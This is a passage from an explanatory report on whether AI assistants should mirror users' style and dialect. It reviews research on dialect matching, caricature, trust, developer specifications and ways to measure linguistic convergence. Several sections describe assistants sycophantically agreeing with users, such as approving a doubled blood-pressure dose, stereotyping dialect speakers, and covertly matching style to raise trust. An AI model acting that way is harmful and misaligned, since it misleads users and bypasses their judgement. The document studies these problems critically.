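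When Kou and colleagues asked open models to write in the user's variety, two of the three families they tested produced AAE features at more than half the rate found in authentic text, so inability doesn't explain the low score for AAE. Preference training may partly explain it. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten series of open models they followed through training.

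Someone who favours matching could reasonably call this unequal treatment, but copying the dialect can make things worse. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to rate replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. With no instruction to imitate, replies to the eight less prestigious varieties scored 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than replies to standard American and British English. Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the user's writing made the stereotyping worse. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but were even more stereotyped.

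*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky et al., 2025) measured both how much people relied on an AI and what they thought of it. In the study, 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 speakers of Queer slang answered hard questions about short videos, such as what colour a woman's watch was. They could accept an AI's suggestion or work out each answer themselves. AAE speakers accepted slightly fewer suggestions when the AI used AAE than when it used Standard English, with an effect size of 0.12 (researchers usually call 0.2 small). They also trusted the AAE version less (0.19) and more clearly preferred the Standard English one (0.44). Queer slang speakers showed no significant difference in reliance, trust or preference, but they felt both more of a human presence and more frustration when the AI used slang.

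The case for a limit depends on the idea that matching always raises trust, and these results count against that idea. They don't help the case for matching much either, since AAE speakers liked the matching version less. Basoah and colleagues also tested something cruder than convergence, because the suggestions were written in advance and participants saw their group's variety regardless of how they themselves wrote. Reliance here meant accepting suggestions, which doesn't show whether participants checked that they were right.

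Some participants objected to the way the AI used their variety. One said that its AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another said that people who use Queer slang "don't talk like that constantly". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave raters a similar description of caricature, which included using dialect features incorrectly and piling them up as no real speaker would. Spelling can have the same effect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), a rater strongly agreed that one model was making fun of Black Americans in a passage full of spellings like "tuh" and "dat". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote stereotyped portrayals of African Americans in an extremely positive tone, which a check for insults would miss.

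Models don't always produce caricature, however. Sandoval and colleagues gave three models examples of real AAE to follow, and Black American raters judged the results about as authentic as transcripts of real speech. The raters mostly disagreed that the text was mocking, but slightly agreed for Llama 3's imitations of tweets. In a survey of 104 Black Americans, though, the most popular choices were for an AI to use standard English or to let the user switch. Participants wanted standard English more in formal settings, and were more willing to let the AI detect their variety when it was completing a text message.

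Speakers may also want an assistant to match their dialect only partly. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties, including Indian and Nigerian English, preferred an assistant that used a lighter dialect than a user would. Some found the heavier version too informal. Developers can apparently control how much dialect an assistant uses. When Kou and colleagues trained a small model on large numbers of examples that rewarded only dialect, it began using dialect with people who had written in Standard English. When they also penalised excessive or unwanted dialect, the model matched users more, with no detectable increase in dialect for people who wrote in Standard English. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers of each variety to decide whether an assistant should match their dialect at all.

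### The pull of a house style

An assistant that writes to everyone in the same way may gradually lead everyone to write like it. If its style is Standard English, speakers of other varieties would change their writing the most.

The main evidence that AI makes writing more uniform comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), whose paper *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. They scored Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts for complexity and found that the scores became less varied after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because much else changed in those years, they also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished 2,000 stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed nearly the same, but the variance in complexity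 fell by 21 to 50%. An exception was when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, where variance rose, though not significantly.

Polishing also made programs less accurate at predicting authors' traits from their writing. The programs more often classified authors as older, male and Democratic.

However, Sourati and colleagues studied writing that AI had edited, not conversations with AI. An editing tool changes a writer's words directly, while a chatbot's house style affects users' own writing only if they pick it up. Users do pick up a computer's words. In experiments by Brennan and colleagues, a user might ask what "college" someone attended and get an answer about their "school". Although the system had clearly understood the question, users switched to its word at the next opportunity 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational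 Agent* (Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski, 2023) also found that people adopted an agent's words even when it understood synonyms.

The evidence on style as a whole is mixed. According to Wu and Cai, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that users moved towards the words and style of one company's language models about as much as people move towards each other's. But in *Mind the Style* (2026), people who used a friendly or direct chatbot for a short task did not clearly adopt its style. Homogenisation would also require users to keep their new habits after the conversation ended.

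Matching would weaken this pull, because a user who says "college" has no reason to change if the assistant says it too. But matching is an indirect answer to the problem that Sourati and colleagues found. A company could address that problem directly by having the assistant preserve a writer's style when editing, while still using its own style when chatting.

### Plain language without mirroring

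People who favour a limit can reply that users need plain language, but not necessarily their own. Furnas and colleagues measured which words people choose, not which words they understand. Few people would pick "erase" as their word for deleting a file, but almost everyone knows what it means. Language models also handle synonyms, so a user no longer has to guess the one word that the computer accepts. Brennan herself advised designers to have a system use consistent terms. In the comments that Basoah and colleagues collected, AAE speakers described the Standard English version as comprehensible more often than the AAE version (15.6% of comments against 2.6%).

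This reply works well for slang, spelling and dialect but less well for the names of things. Konrad's standard terms, such as "plot" and "score", were already plain, but users reported less effort and frustration when Konrad used their words instead. The experiment on broken pacts also suggests that changing an agreed name can slow a listener even when the new name is just as simple. A limit that covered only slang, spelling and dialect would avoid both problems, because the assistant could still call the pills whatever the user called them.

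## The case for a steady style that the user can change

A middle position is to leave most of the decision to the user. The assistant keeps a recognisable voice but adapts it openly in a few practical ways, such as answering a short question briefly or using simpler words for a twelve-year-old. It changes more personal features, such as slang, dialect or emotional intensity, only when the user asks.

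Under this policy, the user who asked about ibuprofen would get the plain reply, without "ur" or "nah". If they then wrote "can you talk more like me", the assistant would write more like them from then on.

Two independent arguments support a steady style that the user can change. The first is that adapting openly, at the user's request, respects the user's judgement, while covert matching bypasses it. The second is that users are harmed when an assistant wrongly agrees with them, however it words the agreement, so developers should train assistants not to flatter users and should leave the style up to them.

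### Chosen and unchosen matching

Suppose two people get the same slangy reply, but only one of them asked for slang. That person knows why the assistant sounds familiar, and has no reason to take the familiarity as a sign of understanding. The other may feel understood without realising that they are reacting to the slang. If the style makes both of them more likely to believe the advice, only the person who asked for it is in a good position to correct for its effect.

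As a rough test of an influence, the company should be able to explain it to the user without embarrassment. There is no harm in telling someone, "I kept this short because your message was short." It would be embarrassing to say, "I wrote 'ur' so that I'd seem more like you," and hearing it might well spoil the effect.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, holds what Claude does unasked to a higher standard than what it does on request. It gives the example of a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments spontaneously than for doing so on the client's instructions. The passage is about harmful outputs in general, but the same reasoning applies to style. If matching a user's style turns out to harm people, a company has less excuse for it when the user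 didn't request it.

The charge of manipulation is easy to overstate, though. People match each other all the time without noticing, and nobody calls that manipulation. The definition also requires an attempt to influence, and there is none if a model converges only because pretraining rewarded consistent text. The charge fits better when a company knows that matching raises trust and keeps the matching for that reason.

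It is also hard to say which adaptations count as open. An assistant that simplifies its wording for a weak reader is guessing from the user's spelling, just as it would be guessing if it copied their slang, and the reader may not notice either change. Announcing the simpler wording ("I've used easier words for you") would be insulting. Some silent adaptation is good service. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect preferences that users hold but wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. Keeping a user's own name for their pills seems to be another example. People who tried the film chatbot Konrad reported less effort when it adopted their words, though they never asked it to.

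The middle position therefore has to let an assistant adapt without being asked where this mainly helps people understand, and require a request where it mainly creates familiarity. In practice, this is close to setting a cap that users can lift on how far the assistant matches certain features of their writing.

Many users never open a settings page, so an option there to lift the limit on style matching would do little for them, and the company's default will decide most people's experience. Letting people ask for a change in ordinary words during the conversation would help, because they wouldn't have to find a menu. *The Adaptation Paradox* also recommends personalisation that users direct, based on people's ratings of a companion chatbot.

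Letting users choose the style is a weaker safeguard when their judgement is in doubt. A man who believes that a chatbot is a messenger may ask it to speak like one, and an assistant that simply deferred to him would do so. Askell and colleagues judge reliance on an assistant by what the person would endorse on reflection. That standard would probably rule out the messenger's voice, but someone has to guess what the man would endorse.

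OpenAI warns about such guesses in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's. It prefers that the model raise considerations the user may have missed, such as the regret that might follow an angry email, and let the user decide. Under this approach, the model would ask the messenger why he wants that voice before using it. Respect for choice doesn't settle whether such a question would help a person with delusions, which is a clinical matter.

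### Agreement as the real harm

Suppose a user writes, "missed my bp pill yesterday so gonna take 2 today, thats fine right". Doubling a dose to make up for a missed one is generally a bad idea. An assistant can choose whether to match the user's style separately from whether to agree.

| | Matches the user's style | Keeps its own style |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | "yeah ur good, just take both" | "Yes, taking both today is perfectly reasonable." |
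| Disagrees | "nah dont double up, just take todays" | "Don't double up. Take today's pill as usual." |

Both replies in the top row are dangerous, and both in the bottom row are safe. The formal reply in the top row may be the worse of the two because it sounds as if a pharmacist wrote it. A limit on matching would move an assistant's replies from the left column to the right, which doesn't help a user who receives bad advice. Training the assistant against sycophancy would move its replies from the top row to the bottom.

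Sycophancy is also easier to test for than excessive style matching. A developer can ask a question twice, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and see whether the answer changes. If the assistant approves a double dose for a user who likes the idea and rejects it for one who doesn't, something is wrong, whatever style it uses. There is no similar test for excessive matching, because nobody has agreed how much is right.

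Developers already say they want to reduce sycophancy. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of "giving empty validation", and to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in the user's interest. In its current Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to say what they think people want to hear, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI came close to the middle position after the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, when it promised to steer its models away from sycophancy and acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference", in a statement reproduced by thevergetoday.pages.dev.

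The argument assumes that matching adds no harm of its own, which the table can't show. If people check advice less when it comes in their own style, the reply at the top left is more dangerous than the one at the top right, and even a model that never flattered anyone would do more damage with its honest mistakes when it matched the user's style. Reducing sycophancy would then lower the risk of matching but not remove it.

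Training a model to write like its users may also teach it to side with them. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude to behave in even a narrow way often changes its broader understanding of what it is. They worry, for instance, that a rule to always recommend professional help could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Applying this to style is a conjecture, but developers could test it by training a model to match users' style and then measuring how often it changes its answers to suit them.

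### When the wording carries the claim

The table works because "nah" and "don't" mean the same thing. Other word choices change a reply's meaning. The clearest example is a loaded name such as "the Watchers", which can imply that the assistant accepts a false belief.

Matching a user's style can also mean matching their certainty. If a user writes "this mole is DEFINITELY nothing" and the assistant answers just as emphatically, it conveys a level of confidence as well as a tone. Askell and colleagues treat this as a matter of honesty and want Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Matching length can mislead too. The rule about missed doses has exceptions for some medicines, and an assistant that keeps to one line because the user did may leave them out. The reply could then mislead the user even if every word is true. Claude's honesty rules also cover this, since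 they forbid creating false impressions through selective emphasis, misleading implications or technically true statements.

But an assistant can use the vocabulary of a belief without endorsing it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice, and the user can still ask what Claude thinks of it. Askell and colleagues ask for more care when a practice could lead to harm, as with alternative medicine.

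This gives a reasonable way to sort the hard cases. It works for tarot, and for a novelist who wants help with a plot about the Watchers, because both sides know they are talking within a framework. It fails for the user who asks whether to change the locks, because that user doesn't regard the Watchers as a framework and so has no reason to ask what the assistant really thinks. A style rule based only on the word couldn't separate these cases, since a word that is harmless in the novelist's conversation would be a false statement in this one.

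An assistant can therefore match a user's spelling, dialect and formality without implying agreement, but it is harder to separate style from agreement in the names a reply uses, how confident it sounds and what it leaves out. The argument still holds if developers define sycophancy broadly enough to include these. A rater who checked only explicit claims would find nothing wrong with a reply that assumed the Watchers were real.

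Even professionals disagree about what counts as style. When OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec in October 2026, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, complained that the deletions included instructions to be curious and to love humanity, which he had never considered stylistic preferences. Personality menus raise the same difficulty. The personalities OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in August 2025 included a "Cynic" and a "Listener", and a user who picks the Cynic is choosing an attitude to their ideas as well as a way of writing.

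### What the developers have published

OpenAI has moved towards letting users set the style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says an earlier edition described a default manner that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and explained how it could change. The October 2026 edition, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. With most of the style rules gone, style should depend more on what users prefer, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

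OpenAI departs from the middle position on a point that matters a great deal to it, which is how a model learns those preferences. The Model Spec has long had weak defaults, called guidelines, that a user can override without saying so. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) let contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history override them. A user who asked for a realistic pirate, for example, had implicitly permitted swearing. Mowshowitz reports that guidelines still work this way, and that OpenAI also tells models in the October edition to use what they know about a person silently or naturally where possible. A user might therefore never learn that the assistant had adapted to them.

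Other rules in the same edition limit the guessing. As KIberblick describes them, the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and a preference it has inferred may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If a user asks how it used context, it should also answer fully and correctly. But users who haven't noticed any matching are unlikely to ask about it, whereas the middle position would make the adaptation visible from the start.

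Anthropic puts more weight on a stable character. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the company wants Claude to interpret itself in ways that help it to be "stable and existentially secure". This stability concerns values and identity, so Claude's style can still vary a great deal, just as a doctor can talk differently to a child and a surgeon without becoming someone else. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it another name and personality, but they can't tell it to abandon its core principles while playing that role.

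Under the constitution, those businesses also set the bounds within which users can adjust Claude's behaviour, and may even stop them from changing the language of the replies. A bank could therefore insist on one house style for every customer. Under the middle position, users could change the style, but in many products the business decides whether they can.

Companies also set tone through system prompts. Many of the prompts for leading models are public, and they generally specify the tone, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. A company can rewrite a prompt overnight, and it can change the model too. In February 2026 OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models to be "more measured and grounded in tone", in a way that better suited each conversation. Users may well have liked the result, but such updates can change the voice for everyone at once without anyone asking, so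 users can't rely on it to stay the same.

Published rules describe how a company intends its models to behave, but the models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The statements covered behaviour in general, so this figure isn't a failure rate for style. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current Spec.

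### Where the law might apply

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the law that comes closest to covering covert matching. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Matching might count as such a technique, since users seldom notice it. But a regulator would also have to show that it appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. That would be very hard, because so little evidence isolates the effect of style. Another ban in the same article, on exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation, fits vulnerable users better, but it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

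California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mainly requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An operator could meet both requirements with a chatbot that copies every user's style. China's internet regulator went further in a December 2025 draft of its rules on human-like AI, which told providers not to make emotional dependence a design goal. Under such a rule, the legality of matching a user's style would depend on why the company did it, and a company that had never measured the effect of matching could plausibly say that it had no such goal.

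## How convergence is measured in a transcript

Researchers have several ways to measure how closely an assistant and a user match, and these can give opposite results for the same conversations. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* examined 148,484 conversations between people and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong, and found that meaning converged in about 77% of them while linguistic style diverged in about 57%.

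### Comparing rates of function words

Language style matching (LSM) compares how often two speakers use one class of function words, such as prepositions. If a and b are the percentages of their words that belong to the class, the score is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where |a − b| is the size of the gap between them. If prepositions make up 8% of a user's words and 6% of an assistant's, the score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. Identical rates score 1. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for eight or nine classes and average the results.

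LSM stays the same if the two speakers are swapped, so it doesn't show which speaker adapted to the other. The assistant in this example may have raised its rate from a usual 3%, lowered it from a usual 8%, or written as it always does. In *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016) describe the extreme case of someone who uses a pronoun only when their partner hasn't just used one. This person avoids a match every time, but if the partner uses pronouns in half of their messages, both people end up with the same rate and an LSM close to 1. A later variant, which *Does It Matter What I Say?* applied to group chats, at least gives each speaker a separate score.

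LSM is also unreliable for single short messages. When neither speaker uses a word class, the formula would divide zero by zero, so researchers often add 0.0001 to the bottom of the fraction, as *Interpersonal coordination in communication* does. The score is then a perfect 1. Blevins and colleagues give an example in which a customer said, "I will take ten." The person serving them offered to add "some baby's breath", while a Llama model asked, "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply counts as the closer match on quantifiers (words like "some" and "few") because neither it nor the customer's message contains one. Only 27% of the utterances used for comparison contained a quantifier, so a model that seldom uses them will often seem to be matching.

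### Whether a message triggers the reply

The coordination score has a direction. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, define it as

P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

where P means probability and the upright line means "given that". Suppose a user sends 100 messages, 40 of which contain a negation such as "not" or "never". The assistant uses a negation in 30 of its 40 replies to those messages, and in 50 of its 100 replies overall. The score is 0.75 − 0.50, or 0.25. A score of zero means that the assistant doesn't react to the user's negations, and a negative score means divergence. Running the same calculation on the user's replies shows how far the user converges to the assistant.

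Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee applied the score to about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts, because a screenwriter who invents both sides of a conversation isn't trying to win over anyone in it. The characters still converged on all nine classes of function words. To avoid noisy estimates, the researchers excluded any pair of characters for whom a relevant count was below 10. Many chats with an assistant would fall below that threshold.

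The score also shrinks when a user uses a feature often. In the example, the assistant used a negation in 75% of its replies to messages with one and in 33% of its other replies (20 out of 60). If it kept these rates with a user who used a negation in 90 of 100 messages, its overall rate would rise to about 71% and its score would fall from 0.25 to 0.04. The score is always zero for a user who writes "ur" in every message, even if the assistant writes "ur" back every time.

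Doyle and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing odds. The odds of a negation were 30 to 10 after a message that contained one and 20 to 40 after a message that didn't, a ratio of six. That ratio stays the same however often the user negates. Their method also handles short conversations better, because it assumes that pairs of speakers behave somewhat alike unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. Earlier work on Twitter using the coordination score had detected no effect of power on convergence, but Doyle and colleagues detected one with their new measure. The method still can't measure convergence with a user who always writes "ur", because there are no messages without "ur" to compare.

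### Words, grammar and meaning

The simplest measure of word overlap is the share of the reply's distinct words that also appear in the user's message. If a user asks "can i take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills" and the assistant answers "Not with your blood pressure pills yet", four of the reply's seven words come from the question, so the overlap is 0.57. If the assistant added 33 new words of explanation, the overlap would drop to 0.10, even though the assistant would still be using the user's name for the pills.

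Another formula, local linguistic alignment, divides the number of shared words by the product of the message's length and the reply's length. The short reply scores 4/(7 × 9), or 0.06. The score cannot exceed 1 divided by the length of the message, so replies to long messages always score low.

An answer about ibuprofen will probably contain the word "ibuprofen", so much of the overlap between a user's words and the assistant's only shows that the assistant stayed on topic. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* tries to avoid this problem by counting only nouns that have at least one synonym, where the language allows it. That helps, but a noun with a synonym in the dictionary may have no good substitute in a given sentence. Laboratory studies have more control. In many of those that Wu and Cai review, a partner names a picture with one of two acceptable words, such as "bus" or "coach", and the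 researchers count how often the participant later uses the partner's word for it. Both words fit the topic, so any difference comes from the choice of word.

Function words can match in category without being the same word. For example, "your" in a reply matches "my" in the previous message because both are pronouns. Doyle and Frank (2016), in *Investigating the Sources of Linguistic Alignment in Conversation*, measured category matching and word repetition separately in phone calls and tweets, and found that most of the convergence came from repeating the same words. A high score for pronouns may therefore mostly reflect people repeating particular words, such as "it".

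Eberstadt compared grammar using a parser, a program that breaks sentences into their parts. The parser produces three rules for "The reader reviewed the paper".

- A sentence can be a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A noun phrase can be an article followed by a noun.
- A verb phrase can be a past-tense verb followed by a noun phrase.

"The dog chewed a sofa" uses all three rules but none of the same nouns or verbs. The measure counts how many of the message's rules reappear in the reply. Rules this common appear in most writing, so Eberstadt's analysis accounts for each rule's frequency. Repeating a rare construction is better evidence of convergence, although some rare constructions may be tied to particular topics.

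Finally, a program can turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measure how close the lists are. *Modeling Interpersonal Linguistic Coordination in Conversations using Word Mover's Distance* (2019) does this word by word, measuring how far the words of one text would have to move to become the words of the other, and then adjusts for each person's tendency to coordinate. Embeddings can capture the similarity between "pills" and "tablets", which word overlap misses. But they are a poor basis for a limit on style because any relevant answer is close in meaning to its question, so a slangy reply about ibuprofen and a formal one could both score highly.

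### Why length distorts the scores

The longer a reply is, the more likely it is to contain any given feature. Suppose negations make up 2% of words, the rate Doyle and Frank report for phone calls. If each word is an independent draw, the chance that a reply of n words contains at least one negation is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The coordination score can't exceed 1 minus that chance.

| Words in the reply | Chance of at least one negation | Upper limit on the coordination score |
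|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.36 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.02 |

An assistant that usually writes 200 words would therefore seem hardly to converge on negation at all, whatever it did.

Message length can also make an assistant seem to converge on a user's wording when it doesn't. Suppose half of a user's messages are 20 words long and get 20-word replies, and the other half are 200 words long and get 200-word replies. The assistant ignores the user's negations, and negations make up a steady 2% of its words. A message with a negation is probably long, so its reply is probably long too and probably contains a negation. The coordination score is 0.16.

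Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, point out that checking whether replies share a feature with the messages they answer would work just as well for words whose second letter is "r". They reanalyzed the Supreme Court and Wikipedia exchanges that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had used to study power. They measured how much knowing whether a message has a feature helps predict whether the reply has it, then repeated the calculation while holding the length of the reply constant. In the Court exchanges, the scores for impersonal pronouns, articles and auxiliary verbs fell to between a fifth and a seventh of their original values. Lawyers had seemed to converge more than judges, but most of that difference disappeared as well.

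This weakens the evidence that people echo the powerful but doesn't remove it, because Gao and colleagues compared groups, such as administrators and other editors, rather than the same editor before and after a promotion. Some convergence at the Court also remained after the correction, most clearly on personal pronouns.

One remedy is to count words instead of messages. Doyle and Frank measure the share of a reply's words that are negations, then compare replies to messages that contain a negation with replies to messages that don't. In simulated conversations with replies of 1 to 50 words, this method recovered the true amount of convergence at every length, while counting messages did not. It assumes that people converge equally strongly in long and short replies. If they mostly echo in their first few words, a long reply will dilute the effect.

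Correcting for the amount of grammatical structure in replies can reverse a result. Eberstadt found that instruction tuning raised the odds of a model reusing a grammar rule by 56%, but lowered them by 40% among replies with the same amount of structure. The uncorrected figure is closer to what users experience, because they see more of their own constructions in a long reply. The corrected figure is better evidence of how strongly the model reacts to what they wrote.

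Differences in message length especially affect comparisons between chatbots and people. In the English data for *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, a message and its reply together average about 430 words and punctuation marks in conversations with ChatGPT, but about 28 to 40 in the two sets of human conversations. The study uses the per-message coordination score. Bhatt and Rios (2021) note in *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions* that this score assumes messages of similar length. Longer replies leave the score less room to rise, while any link between the length of a message and the length of its reply inflates it, so it is hard to tell in which direction the comparison is biased.

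### What to compare a reply with

Comparing a reply with an earlier message from the same conversation is a stricter test than comparing it with an unrelated message, because the topic has probably stayed the same. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared replies with the message just before them and with the other character's previous message. Convergence was always weaker with the earlier message, so a shared topic couldn't explain all of it. Gao and colleagues shuffled the replies within each conversation, which keeps the topic and the speakers but separates each message from its answer. At the Court, the convergence left after correcting for length vanished after shuffling, which suggests that people were reacting to each other's latest words. The Wikipedia result was inconclusive.

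None of these tests shows how much convergence would be normal. To estimate that, Blevins and colleagues developed a substitution method that replaces one speaker's turns in a real human dialogue with text from a model.

1. They gave a model the first five turns of a conversation between two people and told it to continue.
2. The model wrote turn six, in place of the person who had originally written it.
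3. The other person's next turn stayed as it was, the model wrote turn eight, and so on to the end.
4. They compared each model reply, and the human reply it replaced, with the turn just before it.

The human reply is the baseline for the model's reply. Both respond to the same words at the same point in the conversation, so differences in topic largely cancel out. The method also needs few resources, so Blevins and colleagues could run it on 16 models and three collections of dialogue.

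The conversation becomes slightly artificial after the first substitution, because the other person is still answering what a human wrote. The dialogues were practice conversations for English learners, film scripts and radio interviews, none of which is much like asking an assistant about medicines. The human baseline may also be low, so a model that "over-converges" compared with a screenwriter could still converge less than two friends would. In the film scripts, the human lines matched the previous line significantly better than random lines did on only one of the nine classes of function words.

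Another useful comparison is with the speaker's own earlier style. Blevins and colleagues compared turn six with each of the five turns before it. People resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's, and the models showed a similar pattern, resembling the earlier turns of the person they had replaced. Developers of a deployed assistant can also compare its replies to one user with its replies to everyone else. This is the only comparison that works for the user who writes "ur" in every message. If the assistant writes "ur" in 60% of its replies to that user and 1% of those to other people, it has clearly converged, even though its coordination score is zero.

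### Reacting to each message or growing more alike

The coordination score measures how speakers react to each other's latest message, not whether they become more alike over an hour of conversation. Either can happen without the other, so a study of gradual change needs a different design.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, split each conversation in half and discarded a small part in the middle. They checked whether the grammar rules one speaker used in the second half had been used by the other speaker in the first half. As a control, they ran the same check against the first half of a different conversation. In human phone calls, being in the same conversation raised the odds of finding the rule by about 26%. When two copies of GPT-4o with different instructed styles talked to each other, the increase was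 about 22%.

Kandra and colleagues also generated about 500 conversations between one pair of these GPT-4o speakers and compared the two speakers' grammar in successive 200-word slices. The speakers' grammar grew more similar throughout, and fastest at the beginning. All the conversations were on the same topic, which makes them comparable but unlike real chats. The researchers avoided logs of people talking to ChatGPT because every user gives different instructions.

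Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, did use such logs, and compared similarity within conversations with similarity between unrelated ones. They found that the model adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off, while users' pronoun use slowly became more like the model's. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found no consistent change in the coordination score over time. The two results are compatible, because speakers who react to each other at a constant rate can still become more alike as the conversation goes on.

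An assistant that adapts fully in its first reply would look stable from then on. A developer who checked only for growing similarity, or only for reactions to each message, could miss the adaptation.

### An audit that a developer could run

Unlike most outside researchers, developers can rerun the assistant on any message in their logs. They can therefore change the style of a request and keep its content, as Kou and colleagues did with dialects, instead of trying to separate the two afterwards.

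1. Choose the features to test and keep them separate. Texting spellings, function words, names for things, emphasis and length each need their own result. Doyle and colleagues cite research in which pairs did better at a joint task when they matched each other's expressions of confidence, but worse when they matched across the board. A single average would hide such differences.
2. Draw a sample of real requests, with users' permission and personal details removed. Set aside requests to edit or translate a text, where reusing the user's words is the task, and conversations in which the user asked for a particular style.
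3. Rewrite each request in at least two styles, such as casual and formal, and have people check that the meaning hasn't changed. Run the assistant several times on every version, with saved memory off and then on.
4. Measure each feature per word, and compare replies of similar length as well as replies as they come.
5. Ask people who know the subject to answer some of the same requests, which gives a matched human baseline for the kind of conversation the assistant really has.
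6. Go back to the original logs and compare the assistant's replies to each user with its replies to other users who asked about similar things. This can reveal adaptation that builds up over many messages, which single rewritten requests would miss.
7. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole users. Fifty messages from one person aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence.
8. Read a sample of the replies. A count of dialect features doesn't show whether they add up to a caricature.

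Suppose the casual requests contain 60 texting spellings per 1,000 words and the formal ones contain none, while the assistant's replies contain 12 per 1,000 words for casual requests and 1 for formal ones. The requests differ by 60 and the replies by 11, so the replies change 18% as much as the requests do. If human experts' replies to the same requests change only 10% as much, the assistant over-converges by that standard. This percentage is easier to interpret than an LSM score of 0.86 because it describes how much the replies change when only the user's style changes.

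### What a numerical cap could mean

A company could turn that result into a rule, for example that no new model may move more than 20% of the way towards the user's use of texting spellings unless the user asks it to. Engineers could test this before each release and see whether an update had changed how far the model moves, and an outside auditor could repeat the test.

The rule would apply to averages over many replies, so no single reply could break it. It would also need a separate limit for each feature and each measure, because a coordination score of 0.25 is not comparable to an LSM of 0.25, and the same coordination score means something different for a common word than for a rare one.

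A cap on similarity itself would be a mistake. If a company forbade its assistant to exceed an LSM of 0.8, the rule would most affect users who already write like the assistant, because the assistant would have to write less naturally to them to comply. A cap on how far the assistant shifts toward a user's style would not affect these users. Some measures would also be easy to game. For example, an assistant could lower its word overlap by padding every answer, which would make the advice harder to read.

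Choosing 20% would be largely arbitrary until somebody showed how trust or checking changes as an assistant matches a user more closely. A count also treats all borrowed words alike, so an assistant would get the same score for taking up "the Watchers" from a frightened user as for taking up "blood pressure pills" from another.

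## Whether convergence raises trust and lowers scrutiny between people

The case for a limit depends on whether matching someone's style makes them trust the speaker more, and whether that extra trust makes them check the speaker's claims less. Most studies of convergence between people measure whether people like the other person, trust them or do what they want. Very few measure scrutiny, such as whether a listener notices a lie. Many of the studies also look at "mimicry", which includes copying gestures and posture, and results about posture may not apply to writing.

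### Liking

People who talk alike tend to get on. According to *Does It Matter What I Say?*, a meta-analysis found that accommodation consistently went with favourable opinions of a conversation, and divergence with unfavourable ones. But accommodation can mean much more than matching someone's style. *Language Style Matching and Police Interrogation Outcomes* (Richardson, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) cites research in which accommodation included police officers explaining their procedures, which predicted how far citizens trusted and obeyed them. People might well trust an officer who explains what is happening even if the officer talks nothing like them.

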